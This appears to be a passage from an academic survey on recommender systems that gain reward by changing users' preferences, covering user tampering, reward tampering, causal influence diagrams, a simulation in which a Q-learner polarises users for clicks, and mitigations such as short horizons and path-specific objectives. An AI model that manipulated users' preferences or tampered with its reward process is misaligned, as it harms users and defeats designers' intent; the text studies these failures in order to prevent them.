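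An obvious answer is that the models are incomplete. If it matters that conspiracy theories are false, or that Diana set herself a goal of exercising, the modeller should add variables for these facts and let U depend on them. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument relies partly on such gaps, and that anyone can choose a suitable U by hand for a simple example. They doubt that designers could choose one for a social media feed, where almost any item may nudge someone towards a hobby, a holiday or a political party, and each nudge may call for a different judgment.

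Their argument is a convincing case against expecting a general formula, applied to learned rewards, to find the right behaviour. It doesn't show that the right behaviour is unknowable, because it relies on our knowing what Bob and Diana are owed. For the outrage feed, the DR-MDP does better than an ordinary MDP because it distinguishes a change in the reader's taste, which gives two reachable reward functions, from a change in the catalogue, which gives only one. It can represent the change in taste, but it omits the facts about outrage stories that determine whether that change resembles Bob's or Diana's.

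### Parfit and Paul on changing selves

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem as it arises in a person's own choices. Parfit described a "present-aim theory", on which a rational person acts on her present aims and gives no special weight to future ones. The rival "self-interest theory" tells her to do what will be best for her in the long run. Carroll and colleagues match the present-aim theory with initial reward, perhaps recalculated at each decision. They find no clear match for the self-interest theory, because "best in the long run" doesn't specify which preferences determine what is best.

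A feed that followed the present-aim theory and recalculated every day would show the reader ordinary stories for as long as she disliked outrage. But if a random trial or a friend's link gave her a taste for outrage, the feed would switch to it the next day. Under this theory, the feed could not deliberately change her preferences, but it would act on any change that happened by accident.

People can also lose preferences without outside influence. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has completely lost that desire and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. A system that scored her options by preferences recorded years ago would choose the band. Few people would want that, so initial reward needs a rule for when to stop counting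 an old preference.

L. A. Paul's work concerns experiences that a person cannot properly evaluate in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It can teach her what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and it can change her core preferences. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires and tell you it is the best thing ever. Their testimony is sincere, but it reflects the preferences they have as vampires, just as Bob the believer's recommendation of conspiracy theories would reflect his preferences as a believer.

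Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, distinguish two difficulties with transformative experiences. A person can't predict well how valuable such an experience will be for her, and if she foresees that her preferences will change, it is unclear whether only her present ones should guide the choice. A platform may be able to reduce the first difficulty because it has records of many people who have already changed, but those records can't resolve the second. Acquiring a taste for outrage is also a much smaller change than becoming a parent or a vampire, and a reader can usually imagine well enough what it would be like.

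The second difficulty undermines a popular test for nudges, which asks whether people are better off as judged by themselves. In a paper on nudging, Pettigrew credits Paul and Sunstein with the worry that someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values. The outrage feed passes this test whatever it shows, because a reader who has seen only one kind of story, outrage or ordinary, prefers that kind. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, faces the opposite case. Writing her novel would raise her literary standards above the level of the novel, so she will regret her choice whether or not she writes it. The test therefore can't identify the better policy for the feed or the better choice for Cheragh.

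Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew proposes a stronger condition, that the person must approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this condition to whole policies. A policy of showing outrage throughout is not unambiguously desirable, because it scores 1.0 under the reader's initial preferences, while showing ordinary stories scores 4.0.

### Weighting the selves

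Pettigrew also offers a general method for choosing when one's values may change. It treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, each with its own "local" utility function. A University of Bristol description of the project compares the task to combining the judgments of climate scientists about future sea level. Her "global" utility, which should guide the choice, is a weighted average of the local ones:

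$$U_{\text{global}}(o) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(o), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here o is an outcome, uᵢ is the utility function of self i, and wᵢ is that self's weight. This bears on Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that there may be no definitive notion of optimality for people whose preferences change.

For the outrage feed, let w be the weight on θ₀ and 1 − w the weight on θ₁. Ten ordinary stories score 4w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 2w, and ten outrage stories score w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 5w. Ordinary stories score higher if w exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, outrage stories score 3.5 and ordinary stories score 3.0. The method therefore gives an answer for any weights except those that produce a tie, so normative ambiguity does not prevent a consistent choice.

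By the same calculation, the disagreement about Bob and Diana is over how much weight to give the original self. With their numbers, the system should hold back only if that weight is above 20/31, or about 0.65. Someone who wants the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana can give Bob's original self more than that and Diana's tired self less. The weights come from outside the model, so they can differ even though the DR-MDPs are identical. For the same reason, the method doesn't supply the judgment that Carroll and colleagues found missing. In their terms, a fixed weighted average is a single reward function, so it is a form of privileged reward, and choosing the weights amounts to choosing θ*.

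Some natural ways of setting the weights still reward the feed for changing the user's preferences. Pettigrew raises the possibility of favouring the values a person holds for longest. Suppose each self's weight is its share of the ten rounds. If the feed shows outrage in every round, θ₀ gets 0.1 and θ₁ gets 0.9. The score is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 5.5, the same as real-time reward. The feed scores well because it created the self that now has most of the weight. To avoid this, the weights must either not depend on what the feed does or be lower for preferences that the feed induced. The second option requires a view about which changes are legitimate.

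The result also depends on how each self's utilities are scaled. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether one can compare utilities between selves. One option is a "Zero-One Rule", which sets each self's best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0. With equal weights, ordinary stories and outrage then tie at 0.5 each. Outrage won on raw click probabilities only because the converted reader's probabilities span a wider range.

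Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but raise two doubts. First, they ask why a person's weights should be separate from her utilities, since Bob's rating of −100 may already reflect how little he cares about the happiness of a future believer. If so, the weights would count that attitude twice. Second, they worry that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. Suppose the reader always gives a weight of 0.7 to her current preferences. At first those are θ₀, which favours ordinary stories. After one stray outrage story her preferences become θ₁, so θ₁ gets the 0.7 and the best plan for the remaining rounds is outrage stories.

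Pettigrew accepts some instability of this kind and argues that being open to exploitation does not make a person irrational. That may be a good defence of someone choosing for herself, but it is less reassuring when a company chooses for her and earns more from some preferences than from others. If the company asks for her weights again after every story, its policy can raise its own score by changing her so that she gives different weights. Asking only once, before the first story, prevents this but lets her initial self set the weights for all her later selves.

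## When a recommender gains by changing its users

If state 1 of the outrage feed represents a changed taste, outrage stories earn more clicks than ordinary ones over ten rounds only because they change the reader. In a larger model, researchers have a much harder time seeing whether part of a policy's reward comes from changing its users. They look for such gains with causal influence diagrams, which show the paths through which a decision can affect a reward.

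### From a recommendation to a later click

A causal influence diagram has a square for each decision, a diamond for each reward and a circle for every other variable. A solid arrow from one variable to another means the first may directly affect the second. A dashed arrow into a square means the decision-maker knows that variable's value when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

Take an outrage feed with three rounds. In round t, the recommender shows story A_t to a reader with taste θ_t, and C_t is 1 if she clicks. Her click depends on the story and on her taste, and so does her taste in the next round. Solid arrows lead from the first recommendation to her clicks along three routes:

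$$A_1 \to C_1, \qquad A_1 \to \theta_2 \to C_2, \qquad A_1 \to \theta_2 \to \theta_3 \to C_3$$

The direct route to C₁ is ordinary recommending, where she clicks because she likes the story. The routes to C₂ and C₃ pass through her taste, θ. If state 1 instead represents a changed catalogue, those routes pass through the environment variable e, and no route passes through θ. The modeller therefore has to decide what the first story changes before drawing the diagram.

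Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive by a thought experiment. Suppose the recommender could choose how a story affects the reader's taste separately from everything else the story does. If that choice would alter its expected total of clicks, it has an instrumental control incentive on her taste. In symbols, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative story d,

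$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{\theta_d} \mid k\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid k\,]$$

Here U is the total number of clicks, and k is what the recommender knows when it chooses. U_θd is the total if the user's taste developed as though she had seen story d, while all other effects came from the story she actually saw. The definition covers a single decision, so an analyst who applies it to a feed has to fix a policy for the later rounds.

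Suppose that in rounds two and three the policy shows whichever kind of story the reader is more likely to click on. The best first story is then outrage, and the expected total is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.3 clicks. If her taste developed as though that first story had been ordinary, the total would be 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9. The change in her taste adds 0.4 expected clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to change it.

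Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram "admits" this incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, had proved an earlier version and used it to diagram Russell's worry about social media. "Admits" means only that the incentive exists for at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram, so a path shows that the incentive is possible, while the lack of one rules it out. Carey and colleagues prove that such numbers exist whenever there is a path by building a model where each variable on the path copies the one before it.

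For example, suppose the first outrage story reversed the reader's click probabilities, to 0.4 for outrage and 0.1 for ordinary stories. The arrows would stay the same. But a policy that matched stories to her taste would earn 0.4 clicks a round with either taste, so the recommender would have no incentive to change her taste.

An incentive to change a user's taste may not affect what the best policy does. Over two rounds with the original numbers, ordinary stories earn 0.8 clicks and outrage stories earn 0.7, so the best policy shows ordinary stories. The recommender still has an incentive to change the reader's taste, because it would earn 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 clicks if an ordinary story could give her a taste for outrage. But only an outrage story can change her taste, and showing one loses 0.3 clicks immediately and gains 0.2 in the next round.

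Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't be used to compare the strength of incentives, and that the analyst must already know which variables affect which. They also note that an optimal policy can change a variable as a side effect, without any incentive to do so. Carey and colleagues warn about proxies. A recommender with an incentive only to keep readers angry for the evening might choose the same stories as one with an incentive to change their lasting tastes, in which case removing the second incentive would make little difference.

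### Learnable tampering and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use these diagrams to define "user tampering", in which a recommender learns to alter its users' preferences because doing so raises its later reward. In their diagram, S is the platform's record of clicks, R is the reward and θ stands for the interests that the record does not capture. They accept routes that pass only through the record, since a good recommender is supposed to get more clicks. They object to routes such as

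$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

Here a recommendation changes the user's interests, the changed interests affect whether she clicks on the next recommendation, and that click earns the reward.

A recommender has an instrumental goal to bring about a change if it can cause the change and the change raises its expected reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some time. Let π be the learned policy, and let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect later preferences. They say the recommender "exploits" user tampering if and only if π and π′ recommend different things in at least one state.

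The outrage feed shows how the definitions can lead to different conclusions. The table assumes that training finds the best policy for a reader who starts in state 0.

| Rounds | Tampering learnable? | First story under π | First story under π′ | Tampering exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Ordinary | Ordinary | No |
| 2 | Yes | Ordinary | Ordinary | No |
| 3 or more | Yes | Outrage | Ordinary | Yes |

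Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that tampering is learnable for practically all leading RL recommenders. Their diagram supports only the weaker claim that nearly all of these systems have the path. Learnability also requires that some change in users would raise the reward. This seems likely on a feed with millions of users, but showing it requires evidence about those users.

The second definition also differs from induced preference change. Suppose the reader initially clicked on outrage stories with probability 0.5 and ordinary stories with probability 0.4, and seeing one outrage story raised the first probability to 0.6. The recommender would show her outrage stories whether or not they could affect her taste, so π and π′ would be the same, and it would change her taste without exploiting user tampering.

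A recommender can also gain by leaving its users unchanged. Suppose a reader clicks on clickbait with probability 0.6 and on real news with probability 0.4, but a single clickbait story disillusions her, and she then clicks on everything with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and no last round, the best policy shows real news, which yields 4.0 clicks, while starting with clickbait yields at most 1.5. If stories could not affect her, the same training would produce a policy that shows clickbait. Because the two policies differ, the real-news policy exploits user tampering by the second definition, even though it leaves her unchanged. The definition picks out policies shaped by their effects on users, including some that avoid harming them.

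Kasirzadeh and Evans's concept of user tampering is also broad because they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. If a feed shows a reader one boxing column so that she discovers its recipes and clicks on more of them, it could count as exploiting user tampering even if it has only informed her.

Applying the second definition to a real system would take care because training usually involves random choices. Two runs of the same program can produce policies that differ in some rarely visited state even if users never change. An auditor would have to compare many runs with and without the causal link, or use the same random draws in both.

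### Polarising simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulated feed to test whether a learner would exploit user tampering. The feed recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user's θ consists of her probabilities of clicking on a post from each source. The recommender doesn't observe θ, only how many posts from each source it has shown her and how many of those she clicked. Each click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor of 0.999 makes late clicks count almost as much as early ones.

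Kasirzadeh and Evans built a polarisation effect into the simulator. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the program multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random "polarisation factor" that is greater than 1 on average. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't react at all. The rule is loosely based on a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and his colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. In the main text, every click probability is capped at 0.75 so that nobody ends up clicking on everything, but the formula in the appendix sets the cap at 1.

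The recommender learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total reward expected from each action in each state. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple version, without a neural network, because it provably converges towards the best policy. A deep learner might have settled on a harmless policy because it failed to find one that earned more reward. However, the proof assumes a Markov state, and the recorded counts omit the order of the posts, which affects how likely the next click is. A left-wing click before any right-wing post is better evidence of a strong initial preference than the same click after ten right-wing posts. The proof therefore may not strictly apply here, though the learner did find a polarising strategy.

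Each training episode used one of five users, chosen at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each user.

| User | Initial chance of clicking left / centre / right | What the policy mostly shows after its initial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 / 0.1 / 0.1 | Right-wing posts, then left-wing posts |
| Moderate left | 0.3 / 0.25 / 0.1 | Right-wing posts, then left-wing posts |
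| Centrist | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.2 | Centrist posts |
| Moderate right | 0.1 / 0.25 / 0.3 | Left-wing posts, then right-wing posts |
| Strong right | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.4 | Left-wing posts, then right-wing posts |

With a left-wing user, the policy spends most of the first quarter of the episode on centrist and left-wing posts, and her responses reveal her leanings. In the second quarter it mainly shows right-wing posts. She clicks on only one in ten of these, but they strengthen her preference for left-wing posts. In the second half the policy mostly shows left-wing posts, which she now clicks on more often than she did at the start. The policy goes through the same phases with users whose click probabilities did not occur in training.

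The strategy increases total clicks because the episode is long. Suppose the polarisation factor is always 1.05. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately, but adds 0.02 to the chance of a click on each later left-wing post. This increases total clicks if more than 15 left-wing posts follow, so a policy would stop polarising her at about the middle of the episode. With a factor of 1, showing her the right-wing post would never increase total clicks.

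The simulation shows that an ordinary learner can discover such an effect from clicks alone and build a strategy around it. It gives no evidence that real people respond this way, or strongly enough to matter, because the program assumes the response. The program also assumes that centrists can't change, though real centrists might well be open to influence. The simulated centrists are still useful as a control group, because the policy polarises only the users on whom the effect works.

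Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a much cruder recommender, which picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever source has had the highest click rate. Its total reward was similar to that of the learned policy. They find this alarming, because a policy that does not systematically polarise users would have earned about as much, yet training produced the polarising one every time they repeated it. The result also suggests that systematic polarisation gained little over a simple rule in this simulator. But the crude recommender's total includes some clicks from users it has polarised by accident, because its ten random posts include, on average, more than three from the side that a left-wing or right-wing user opposes.

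A direct test of the second definition would train the same learner with the polarisation factor fixed at 1 and compare the two policies. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead compare the learned policy with the crude recommender and with random recommendations. Their conclusion is still convincing, because if tastes were fixed, a learner that had already identified a left-wing user would gain nothing by showing her posts she ignores for a quarter of the episode.

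*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* starts from this simulation but gives its learners rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner is more worrying in one respect, because it is rewarded only for clicks. The later paper states that it does not aim to prove that tampering is happening now, or even that current systems are capable of it.

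### Tampering with the transition or with the reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call what their recommender does "transition tampering", because they place θ in the transition function. This makes the user part of the environment, and the reward function, which gives 1 for every click, never changes.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) treat reward as the output of a process that includes the programmed reward function, the information it receives and any user feedback that trains it. They count inappropriate influence on any part of this process as reward tampering. One of their examples is the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect users' emotions to get more "likes". They write that if this is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, present-day algorithms already tamper with their reward process.

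Their main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds. Two floor tiles control the reward for each kind of object, and stepping on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The settings wrongly reward rocks at first, but they become correct if the agent visits a tile that represents the user. A standard RL agent's best policy is to set both values to +1 and collect everything.

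Whether this is tampering depends on how the tiles are described. The states, actions and rewards alone show only an agent that walks over some parts of the floor and then earns more. Everitt and colleagues conclude that reward-function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". To identify it, the analyst also has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and how the agent was supposed to treat it. The outrage feed raised the same difficulty, because its click probabilities could not show whether state 1 was a changed reader or a changed catalogue.

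Kasirzadeh and Evans compare user tampering only with tampering that alters the reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe another kind, in which the agent corrupts the function's input instead. A self-driving car, for example, might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived. User tampering in a feed seems closer to this second kind. If the site counts clicks as evidence that a story was useful to the reader, then a policy that makes her click on useless stories has corrupted that evidence.

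But that description fits only if the site has some purpose beyond giving people what they currently like. If clicks are meant to measure only what a user currently likes, the polarised user's clicks measure it just as well as her earlier ones did. Everitt and colleagues allow for this in their remark about social media, since they assume that the intended task is to serve useful content.

### Which fixes carry over

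The choice of name matters mainly because the remedies differ. Everitt and colleagues analyse four designs that protect a reward function from tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that three of them can't work on a feed and that the other raises unsolved problems.

| Design | How it chooses actions | Main difficulty on a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, expecting changes | Rates the future by today's reward function, and allows for later versions of itself that will follow a different one | Users' tastes affect the recorded state |
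| Direct learning | Treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown, and users' responses as evidence about it | Users' tastes affect the recorded state, and they are not fixed |
| Counterfactual reward function | Uses the reward function that would have developed under a safe policy | Users' tastes affect the recorded state |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Rates the future by today's reward function, and plans as though it would control all later actions | Someone must supply a model of the user's tastes |

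The first three designs in the table assume that the parameters of the intended reward function don't affect how the state develops, an assumption Everitt and colleagues call "uninformative". This holds in the grid, where the designer's wish for diamonds doesn't affect where they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans replace the designer's wish with the user's interests and find that the assumption fails, because her interests determine her clicks and the state is a record of clicks. They argue that if the platform removed the clicks from the state, the recommender would have nothing to learn from.

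This obstacle depends partly on what the modeler includes in the state. In one of Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, an agent that doesn't know its reward function remembers past rewards and learns from them. A modeler could likewise store clicks as remembered rewards, outside the state. The arrow from θ would then lead to the reward, which the assumption permits. On a real feed, though, a reader's tastes also affect whether she comes back tomorrow and what she shares with her friends. Any sensible model would include those facts in the state, so the assumption would still fail.

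Direct learning has a further problem that better record-keeping cannot solve. It needs a fixed target, but its target is the reader's taste, which the recommender can change. The designer could instead target the reader's original taste, which is fixed, but the reader's later clicks would then be poor evidence because the feed may have created the taste behind them.

The placement of θ matters most for the design that ignores preference changes and rates the future by today's reward function. Suppose an engineer applies this design to the ten-round outrage feed with the site's existing reward function, which gives 1 for a click. That function will be the same tomorrow, so the design changes nothing, and the best policy still shows outrage. If the engineer instead puts θ in the reward function, as a DR-MDP does, today's function is R_θ₀. It rates ordinary stories above outrage, so the best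 policy under the same design shows ordinary stories.

Getting this benefit takes more than a change of notation, because the site cannot observe R_θ₀ directly. In the adapted design that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe, the platform would first model the user's preferences and then reward the recommender for the engagement this model predicts, regardless of what she actually clicks. They ask how anyone could learn a detailed enough model, and how it could track changes that the feed did not cause. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a recommender that relies on an old model will keep showing her very little political content.

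Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, provide some evidence that the two kinds of tampering are less separate than Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest. They class both users' preferences and reward functions as "delicate" state, meaning state that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. Rewards for preferences are hard to specify because there may be no acceptable ranking of preferences. Reward functions are hard to protect with rewards because an altered function may no longer penalize the agent for altering it. Their framework lets delicate variables affect the rest of the state, so it does not need the assumption that fails on a feed. Their path-specific objectives exclude the effect of an action on reward through delicate variables, and they apply to both preferences and reward functions.

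Much of the dispute is therefore about where to place θ. Moving it from the transition function to the reward function changes the name of the problem and whether a ready-made design has any effect, but the reader and her clicks stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Evans are right about a difference that doesn't depend on notation. In the grid, the designer always wants diamonds, so there is a correct setting for the agent to leave alone. A reader's taste has no correct setting, because it may change for good or bad reasons while she uses the feed. Under either name, the recommender needs a standard for her taste, either a record of what it was or an estimate of how it would have developed without the feed's influence.

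## Methods that limit induced preference change

Even without a record of a reader's original taste or an estimate of how it would have developed, a designer can try to remove the recommender's incentive to change it. The simplest way is to shorten the horizon over which the recommender maximizes reward.

### Short horizons

In the paper that introduced the DR-MDP, Carroll and colleagues describe three effects of the horizon. If a change in taste takes thirty rounds to bring about, a recommender trained with a horizon of ten can't learn that the change would bring more clicks. If the change takes one round, it may still lose more clicks than it gains before the horizon ends. Both effects are reasons to use a short horizon. But some influence increases clicks immediately and does harm later, and training with a short horizon leaves out that harm. Researchers had earlier disagreed about whether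 to shorten or lengthen the horizon, partly because they were considering different effects.

A theorem in the same paper concerns the second effect. It covers a person who starts with preferences θ₀ and changes permanently to θ₁ if the system takes a particular "influence action" in a state it can reach. Nothing in the model is random. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per round over an unlimited future, s₀ the initial state, s₁ the state just after the influence action, and Π₀ the set of policies that never change the person's preferences. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive ε,

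$$\bar r(\pi, s_1, \theta_1) \;-\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \epsilon$$

Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person's preferences.

The outrage feed meets this condition if state 1 is a changed taste. The first outrage story loses 0.3 clicks and each later one gains 0.2, so showing outrage increases total clicks if the horizon is at least three rounds. A weaker effect only lengthens the horizon needed. If the converted reader clicked on outrage with probability 0.41 instead of 0.6, each later story would gain 0.01 clicks, and the horizon would have to be at least 32 rounds.

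The theorem weights all rounds equally. If later rounds are discounted, the gain from a weak effect on preferences may never make up for the initial loss. In the 0.41 case, outrage yields more reward only if the discount factor γ exceeds 0.968, compared with 0.6 in the original feed. The theorem also doesn't cover tastes that fade or that chance events can reverse, though a one-time loss followed by repeated gains may still lead to the same result.

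The earlier clickbait example illustrates the opposite danger. One clickbait story lowers the reader's later chance of clicking on anything to 0.1, but a recommender with a horizon of one round still shows it, because the immediate chance of a click is 0.6 for clickbait and 0.4 for real news. A recommender that plans for two rounds and makes a new plan every round shows real news first, because real news followed by clickbait would earn 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 expected clicks, while clickbait first would earn at most 0.7. It repeats this calculation every round, so it never shows the clickbait it planned for the second round.

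| Rounds in the plan (new plan every round) | Outrage feed | Clickbait feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary stories | Clickbait |
| 2 | Ordinary stories | Real news |
| 3 or more | Outrage | Real news |

A two-round plan avoids both harms in this example, but it might not with other numbers. To choose a horizon for a real feed, a designer would need to know how soon each kind of influence raises the system's reward and how soon its drawbacks appear. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but by the theorem, longer horizons could also make other kinds of influence worthwhile.

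### When training restores the incentive

A one-round horizon does not guarantee a myopic system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent. They found that changing the training method can reveal an incentive that a short horizon had hidden, even when the reward stays the same.

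A recommender can cause two kinds of change in the data it learns from. A "covariate shift" changes who the users are, and a "concept shift" changes what a given user likes. Both can raise the click rate. Suppose a fifth of a feed's readers like outrage stories, and three quarters of the others leave. The share who like them rises from 20% to 50%, and the click rate on those stories rises from 0.20 to 0.35, although nobody's taste has changed. An analyst therefore has to follow the same people over time to detect a change in taste.

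Krueger and colleagues tested for hidden incentives with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its past self. In each round, defecting raises the current reward by 0.5, while cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. A learner that maximises only the current round's reward should always defect, which is the intended behaviour in this test. Cooperating resembles showing a reader an outrage story she dislikes to get more clicks from her later.

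Ordinary learners with a discount factor of zero almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many copies of a learner at once and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent overwriting, the learners often cooperated, even though each still learned only from its current reward. One reason is that the outer loop compares copies after several rounds, when the ones that cooperated earlier have started to benefit.

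A platform might manually create a similar outer loop by running several one-step rankers for a month and keeping whichever gets the most clicks. This choice will favour a ranker that happened to give readers a taste for outrage in the first week.

The learners also cooperated in some runs where the outer loop acted after every round, which a longer period of comparison can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner's past and present actions are correlated. A learner that usually repeats its last action defects mostly after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates mostly after cooperating, for a reward of 0. If it doesn't take its last action into account, cooperating seems to earn more. To check this, they ran Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. With a specially chosen starting point, 10 of 30 runs ended in mostly cooperating,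 but without it the learner always came to defect.

The same confusion could arise on the outrage feed. Suppose each reader visits ten times, and a one-step learner keeps no record of what each reader has seen. If it always shows outrage, it observes a click rate of 0.55 on outrage and about 0.22 on an occasional ordinary story, because most readers' preferences have already changed. If it always shows ordinary stories, it observes a click rate of 0.40 on ordinary stories and about 0.10 on an occasional outrage story. In both cases, the kind of story it already shows has the higher click rate, so a learner that shows outrage could go on converting new readers indefinitely without planning beyond the next click.

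Krueger and colleagues' remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the later benefits of its actions go to another learner. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to its original level, though some small populations with frequent overwriting still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method did not work on the simulated news feed built by Krueger and colleagues, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The simulation included two effects: putting an article at the top raised the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. To test whether an outer loop would enlarge these effects, Krueger and colleagues ran 20 copies of the recommender and selected the most accurate every ten steps.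 With this selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests shifted sooner and further.

In typical runs, a single type of user dominated the audience after a few hundred steps. At a given level of accuracy, selection increased the two shifts for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate and reduced them for less accurate ones. Context swapping made little difference to the shifts, and Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable for such a feed. As the copies of the audience diverge, the best recommendation in one may not be the best in another.

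### Scoring by a frozen model

A platform can also keep a long horizon and reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a frozen model of the reader's initial preferences. Farquhar and colleagues trace this design to *Agent Incentives*, the paper that defined instrumental control incentives. On the outrage feed, such a model always rates ordinary stories above outrage, so the recommender gains nothing by changing the reader's preferences.

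This objective is the "initial reward", one of the eight ways of scoring a changing person, so it has the same failures, including lock-in. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on a model of what its user, Charlie, wants at the outset. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a frozen model can also go out of date when tastes change for reasons unrelated to the feed.

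Refitting the model periodically to remedy this can restore the recommender's incentive to change users' preferences. Suppose the platform refits after five rounds, and the recommender maximises its total score over ten. Showing ordinary stories throughout scores 4.0. The recommender does better by showing ordinary stories for four rounds, then outrage in the fifth, just before the refit, and in every round after it. The first five rounds score 4 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.7 under the old model, and the last five score 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 under the new one, for a total of 4.7. To prevent this, the platform has to end the recommender's horizon at each refit.

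Proxy variables, which carry information about a person's tastes without being labelled as tastes, cause a different problem. Models of clicks usually take a person's recent behaviour as an input. If the platform freezes the model's formula but keeps updating the person's history, the predictions will still respond to what the feed has shown her. Suppose the formula correctly predicts a 0.6 chance of a click on outrage for anyone with an outrage story in her history. Ten outrage stories then score 5.5, as they did with real clicks.

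The platform could also freeze the history, but then the model could not detect that a reader has just read six risotto recipes and wants something else. The platform could instead keep only the inputs that don't reveal lasting tastes, but it would have to know which inputs those are. The time of night when the reader opens the app, or how long she stays, may reveal an acquired taste for outrage almost as well as a list of the stories she has read.

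### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues treat the frozen model as a special case of their path-specific objectives. The designer first divides the state into the "delicate" part z, such as the user's preferences, and a "robust" part s, which the system may freely use. For each possible action a, the objective uses the reward that would follow if a had its usual effects on s while z developed as it would have under a default action ā:

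$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{path}}(a) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

Here 𝒰 is the total reward, π is the policy the system expects to follow later, and Z_ā is the course of the delicate state under the default action.

In the outrage feed example, which runs for three rounds, the reader's taste is the delicate state and an ordinary story is the default. The objective leaves out the 0.4 clicks that come from changing her taste, so showing an outrage story first scores 0.9. An ordinary story scores 1.2, so the recommender shows that instead.

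Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating the default course of z by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how z usually develops, or holding z at its current value. The third option resembles a frozen model, except that the system can update that value at every decision.

A small puzzle illustrates the effect of updating. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, and the short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in the path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is marked as delicate and held at its present value, the agent takes the long way, because it gets no credit for clearing the path. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

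A feed using such a recommender would show boxing content to a reader who had taken up the sport by herself. It would also do so if its random trials had caused her interest, because the objective removes the reward for causing a change in preferences but does not reverse one that has already happened.

#### A test with preferences delicate and loyalty robust

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, marking users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, which determines how often each type of user returns. This reflects a judgement that a platform shouldn't try to change what people like but may win their loyalty with good service. When the outer loop compared recommenders, it scored each as though preferences had followed a default course. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three ways of estimating that course and ran the experiment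 100 times from different random starting points.

All three versions reduced preference drift by a similar amount, though the version that simulated a random recommender as the trusted policy worked slightly better than the other two. The recommenders remained about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. As intended, loyalty drifted about as fast as under ordinary training. Context swapping at first reduced preference drift by slowing learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and ended with more drift.

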